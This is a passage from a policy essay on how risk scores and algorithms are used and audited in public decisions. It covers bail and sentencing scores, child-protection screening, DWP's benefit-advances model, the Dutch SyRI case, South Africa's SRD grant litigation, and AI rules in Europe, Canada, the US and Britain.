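Judges have also used their discretion in ways that testing the score alone would not reveal. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that they could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff for a lenient recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to prison or jail got one.

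Judges were especially reluctant to follow high scores for young defendants. Introducing the scores raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 15. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, although it raises the risk score. A judge who overrides the score for this reason may be pursuing a different objective rather than making a prediction error, but the override still limits what the score can achieve. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

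Racial gaps did not clearly change across the state as a whole, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations to be lenient in bail decisions also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

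A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids some of the difficulties of these comparisons. The court numbered cases in order of arrival and, in effect, randomly determined whether the judge saw scores for the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one (Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Eiermann and colleagues count the trial among several that found uneven, modest or statistically insignificant effects.

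All this evidence concerns numerical scores in courts and child protection. There seems to be no comparable field experiment on benefit-fraud investigators or on officials who get advice from a language model. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on risk scores or look for familiar patterns. This warning is plausible but needs testing.

### Safeguards

Hiding the score from investigators should stop them from looking harder at high-scoring cases. Allegheny and the larger Colorado trial both showed the score only to the staff who chose which families to investigate. Grimon and Mills found no marked change in how investigators behaved, which is encouraging. But no investigators saw the score, so there was no comparison group to show whether hiding it made a difference.

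Hiding the score also achieves little if caseworkers receive only flagged cases, because they can guess that each one was flagged. Mixing in random cases, as DWP does with benefit advances, makes that guess less reliable. If a caseworker gets 90 flagged claims and 10 random ones, guessing that a claim was flagged will be right 90% of the time, but with 50 of each it will be right only half the time. Adding random cases also means checking more people whom nobody suspected. No trial seems to have measured how much the mixture changes caseworkers' behaviour.

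Another safeguard is to make the score's recommendation the default and require officials to give a reason for departing from it. The Allegheny results suggest that this can reduce unequal treatment of people with the same score, but it also passes on more of whatever bias the score contains. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children fell under the original mandatory rule.

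Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) show in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* that capping overrides at a small share of decisions may not stop an official from defeating the policymaker's aims. Suppose an algorithm divides 100 training places equally between women and men from a pool of 1,000 jobseekers. An official who may change 40 of the 1,000 decisions (4%) can take places from 20 women and give them to 20 men, which cuts women's share of the places from 50% to 30%.

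### Measuring the final decisions

Testing only Allegheny's score would have shown a racial gap of 18 points, when the gap in actual investigations was 7. In Virginia's most responsive courts, it would have missed the judges' greater leniency towards white defendants. These cases support Osoba and colleagues' recommendation to audit the whole system. An audit should compare groups' scores and final decisions, and record how often officials override the score in each direction for people with the same score. It should also measure how thoroughly officials investigate, for instance by counting the hours spent or documents requested.

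An agency can learn what the score adds by hiding it in a random share of cases, as the Wisconsin court did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses that trial to compare the judge's decisions with and without the score. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with a score and the score alone. These designs are weaker when the same official handles cases both with and without the score, because habits learned from the score may carry over. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to study how such behaviour can distort a trial's results.

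Caseworkers who dismiss a larger share of the flags on one group may be favouring that group or correcting a score that is too high for it, and override rates alone don't show which. A benefits agency could find out by giving a random sample of the dismissed flags a blind second check. If that check finds fewer errors among the dismissed claims from that group than among those from other groups, the caseworkers were probably right to dismiss more of them.

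## Who audits governments, and what do the audits change?

An agency holds the records it needs to check its own decisions, but it may not want to publish what it finds. Outsiders are freer to publish, but they depend on others for access, and some have to accept the system's objective as given.

| Who examines the system | Powers and access | Can they question the objective? | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
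| The agency itself | Has all the records and can change the system | Yes, within the law | DWP promised to retrain its advances model |
| National audit office | Can see official documents and report to the legislature, but can't order changes | Only partly (in Britain, not the merits of a policy) | The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations on its audits |
| Equality or data regulator | Can usually demand information, and may be able to fine or sue | Only if the objective breaks the law it enforces | The Dutch data regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over childcare benefits |
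| Court | Can strike down a rule, but mostly sees what the parties submit | Yes, by comparing it with a statute or constitution | A Dutch court ended the SyRI program |
| Journalists and campaigners | No formal powers; they rely on leaks, information requests and cooperation | Yes | Dutch ministers apologised for the student-grant checks |

### Auditors and regulators

The National Audit Act 1983 gives Britain's National Audit Office access to departments' documents, but does not entitle it to question the merits of their policy objectives. The auditors can tell the Department for Work and Pensions that a model is bad at finding fraud, or that nobody knows what it cost, but not that catching fraud matters less than paying people quickly.

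This limit affects what the audits change. Trendall traces the advances model to the office's 2020 audit, which reported that online applications had proved vulnerable to fraud. DWP responded with new controls, including the model. The audit therefore changed how DWP treated claimants by adding checks. The auditors had estimated how much money was lost to fraud, but there was no estimate of the harm to honest claimants.

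A few years ago, the National Audit Office and its counterparts in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany wrote a guide to auditing machine learning. They warn that developers often focus on one numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness, transparency and compliance with the law. The officials who will use a model may also fail to tell its developers what they need. An auditor can look for this kind of mismatch, such as the American hospital's use of cost to predict need, without having an opinion on health policy.

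Regulators can be just as dependent on the agency. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the EU citizens' watchdog, took no further action on the advances model in August 2026 after its staff visited DWP and saw classified information. That is better access than any campaigner has had. But the IMA also took assurance from DWP's own fairness assessment, the model's entry in a public register, and reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator. The register entry's section on the model's impact repeats the fairness assessment's conclusion and links to it, so the two are not independent sources. The IMA's decision doesn't describe any tests by its own staff.

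### Registers and secrecy

The register is part of the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which sets out what public bodies should publish about the algorithms they use. Ministers introduced the standard in 2021, but departments published almost nothing until the government made records mandatory in 2024. By April 2026 there were 125 records, all but nine published since the start of 2025. The requirement comes from government guidance and isn't yet a legal duty.

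The Department for Work and Pensions published its record for the advances model in December 2025, more than three years after the model's launch. The record describes the type of model and explains that claimants can appeal against a caseworker's decision in the usual way. DWP withheld 17 fields, citing the exemption in freedom of information law for material that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. Anyone refused information under that law can complain to a regulator. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework" because the register has no such route.

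DWP had reason to hide the model's features and threshold from fraudsters. It also withheld the model's version number and its description of how complete and representative the training data are. It's hard to see how either would help a fraudster, and the description of the data is one of the first things someone looking for bias would want. In the field about alternatives to the model, DWP wrote only that its various fraud controls complement one another.

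DWP has been too cautious before. In 2024, according to the Public Law Project, it refused to publish its fairness analysis in case fraudsters worked out how the model operated. The Project had sent DWP a legal letter setting out eight possible grounds of challenge. A year later DWP published a new assessment with ratios for several age groups and for non-UK nationals. If it could safely release those figures in 2025, it could probably have released similar ones in 2024.

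The model saved £4.4 million over three years, so if publishing everything had made it useless, DWP would have lost about £1.5 million a year in direct savings. That figure excludes any deterrent effect and the risk that the details might help fraudsters get past DWP's other checks. Full publication could therefore still be a mistake, but the case against it has to rest on those indirect effects.

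A better arrangement would be to publish the objective, the data sources and the results for each group, and to show the features and threshold only to an inspector with security clearance. The inspector would need to run independent tests and publish its findings. The IMA had the access to do this, but its published decision contains only a general assurance.

### The SyRI judgment

A government can also lose in court because it kept its system secret. When Dutch campaigners challenged SyRI, the welfare fraud program, the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. Without the model, the District Court of The Hague couldn't check how the program worked or whether it discriminated. In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI was too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private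 lives, and the government did not appeal.

The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim but objected to the means. A department could read the judgment as permission to build a similar system with better documentation.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), a South African High Court judge went further and found that the government's checks had an unlawful purpose. The case concerns the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults under 60 who have little or no income. According to the judgment, people could apply only online. The social security agency, SASSA, then searched for them in government databases and asked their banks whether they had received more than R624 that month.

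Both checks excluded people who qualified. The databases still listed people as receiving student aid or unemployment insurance after those payments had ended, and the bank check counted every deposit as income. Suppose an applicant earns R500 in a month and a sister sends R200 for their mother's medicine. The deposits total R700, so the applicant gets no grant, although only R500 is theirs to live on.

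Applicants for the SRD grant could appeal a refusal, but they couldn't submit new evidence. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the organisations that brought the case put the databases' error rate at 33% and the share of appeals that fail at 99%. The 99% figure doesn't show that the original refusals were right, because the people hearing the appeals had only the information that had led to the refusals.

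The judge, Leonard Twala, compared the checks with the purpose of the statute, which is to help people who can't support themselves. Twala agreed that a programme on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, and allowed the questions about income to stay on the application form. But SASSA had continued to use databases it knew were out of date, and had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its own reports. The government also accepted that more than 18.3 million people had insufficient means, yet it budgeted for only 10.5 million. Twala concluded that the checks were meant to reduce the number of recipients and save money. Twala could reject that objective without choosing a better one, because Parliament had already set the programme's objective in the statute.

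It isn't clear how many people the checks themselves excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new rules made applications online-only. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the digital process. But the new rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have cut approvals regardless of how people applied.

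The remedy is also open to criticism. The claimants had suggested, as a fallback, that SASSA report to the court within six months on how it would fix the bank check. Judge Twala instead struck down both checks, which would leave SASSA relying mostly on what applicants say about themselves. The judge was more cautious about money. The order requires a plan to raise the grant and the income limit but sets neither figure, because budgets are a matter for the executive.

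The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people without phones or internet access. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion a year, compared with R36 billion for the 8 million who receive the grant now. The Treasury must therefore have assumed a larger grant, a higher income limit or both.

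Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not given its judgment on 25 November. Almost two years after the claimants won, the grant is still R370. The government has extended it until March 2028, but the Treasury insists that the policy meant to replace it must wait for the ruling in their case.

### Current rules in Europe

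The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists access to essential services among these uses, so the stricter duties apply to many decisions about public benefits. Developers must manage risks and examine their data for bias, and public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using such a system.

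These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits model launched in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years without meeting the rules, while one launched in January 2028 would have to meet them immediately. This gives departments a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would reduce bias.

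Under the same regulation, both developers and users of AI systems may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias where strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough, so an agency that could get group counts from a statistics office might have to use those instead. They must also protect the sensitive data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and keep it from other parties, possibly including outside auditors. For an agency that uses a system someone else developed, the new provision permits this use of sensitive data but creates no duty to test for bias.

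Equality bodies can request documents about an AI system from the authority that supervises it, and that authority must get them from the developer or user if necessary. This should help regulators that have little technical access of their own, though the documents may not reveal much if the agency never ran the right test.

The Act's definition of AI creates a bigger gap. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, but generally not those that only apply rules written by people. The scoring rule for Dutch student grants, Australia's Robodebt and South Africa's bank check would probably fall outside it. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, would still apply to systems like these in Europe.

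### Rules in Canada, the United States and Britain

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers simple rules as well as machine learning. Before a federal department launches a system, it must test for unintended bias and publish an impact assessment. The department explains in the assessment questionnaire why it wants to automate the decision, and its answers determine which of four impact levels applies to the system. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. However, the directive binds only federal institutions, while provinces run many of the services that poorer people rely on.

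In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The previous administration had also told agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The new memorandum dropped that separate instruction, although impact assessments must still consider civil rights.

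Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so people can still sue where one allows it. But most of the unequal results that auditors find in algorithms are unintended, so federal officials are now less likely to act on them. Agencies also have less reason to measure a racial gap if nobody will hold them responsible for it.

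Britain relies mainly on older law. The Equality Act requires public bodies to give due regard to eliminating discrimination in everything they do. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in this duty because it never took reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, though the court had no clear evidence that it was. That ruling makes it risky for a department to plead ignorance of bias in its systems. Amnesty International made a similar point about the advances model in evidence to MPs, which Trendall quotes, arguing that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, while treating the lack of data as an excuse.

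### Do audits change outcomes?

No controlled study seems to compare audited systems with similar unaudited ones. The known cases also make audits look more effective than they are, because an audit that changes nothing attracts less attention.

Governments often act on audits, but they seldom check whether their decisions became fairer. The IRS cut its audits of low-income workers' tax credits but can't tell whether the racial gap in audit rates narrowed, and Amsterdam replaced its welfare model with caseworkers it knew to be biased. The Dutch government is compensating students for past checks, but that doesn't show that its current checks are fair.

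The hospital software is a better example because its manufacturer tried a different label and then measured the bias again, although that test used records and did not follow what happened to patients. DWP could provide similar evidence by publishing the same ratios, including those for couples, before and after it retrains the advances model.

Audits may also improve systems that nobody hears about, because a department that expects an audit may fix a problem beforehand. This effect could be large, but it wouldn't be visible in these cases.

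### Can an audit make a bad objective look respectable?

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) warn of "bias laundering". Officials make a political choice about what a system should predict, and engineers turn it into a technical target. Auditors then test the system only against that target, so the original choice reaches the public with an auditor's approval. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. For example, a system for cutting off benefits could treat everyone cruelly and still pass every test of equal treatment.

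They want auditors to establish who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered, who controls the data and the model, who benefits and who bears the errors, and how people can contest a decision. They would also count the delays, paperwork and appeals that a system imposes on people as part of its performance. This would help to estimate the harm of a wrongful investigation, which the threshold rule requires and departments tend to leave out. Affected people should have a say in the objective before a system launches, as well as a way to report harm afterwards.

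The warning is fair, and the IMA's use of DWP's own conclusions shows how an agency's judgement can gain authority as others repeat it. But the article's main example is the hospital software, and researchers exposed its objective by measuring how ill the patients were, as a good audit would. Ragnedda and Ruiu also overstate what a better label would have achieved, because the simulation they rely on used information no hospital has in advance. They accept that audits are necessary and disagree with conventional auditors mostly about what to examine.

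The South African claimants also needed measurements. They could cite the gap between the 18.3 million people with insufficient means and the 10.5 million budgeted for, and the 10% to 15% of approved applicants who went unpaid each month. These figures don't compare one group with another, so an audit confined to error rates by race or sex might have passed the grant's checks while millions of eligible people went without the grant. Auditors who can't question a policy can still measure a system against the purpose in its statute. For a benefit, that means estimating how many eligible people the system refuses or never reaches.
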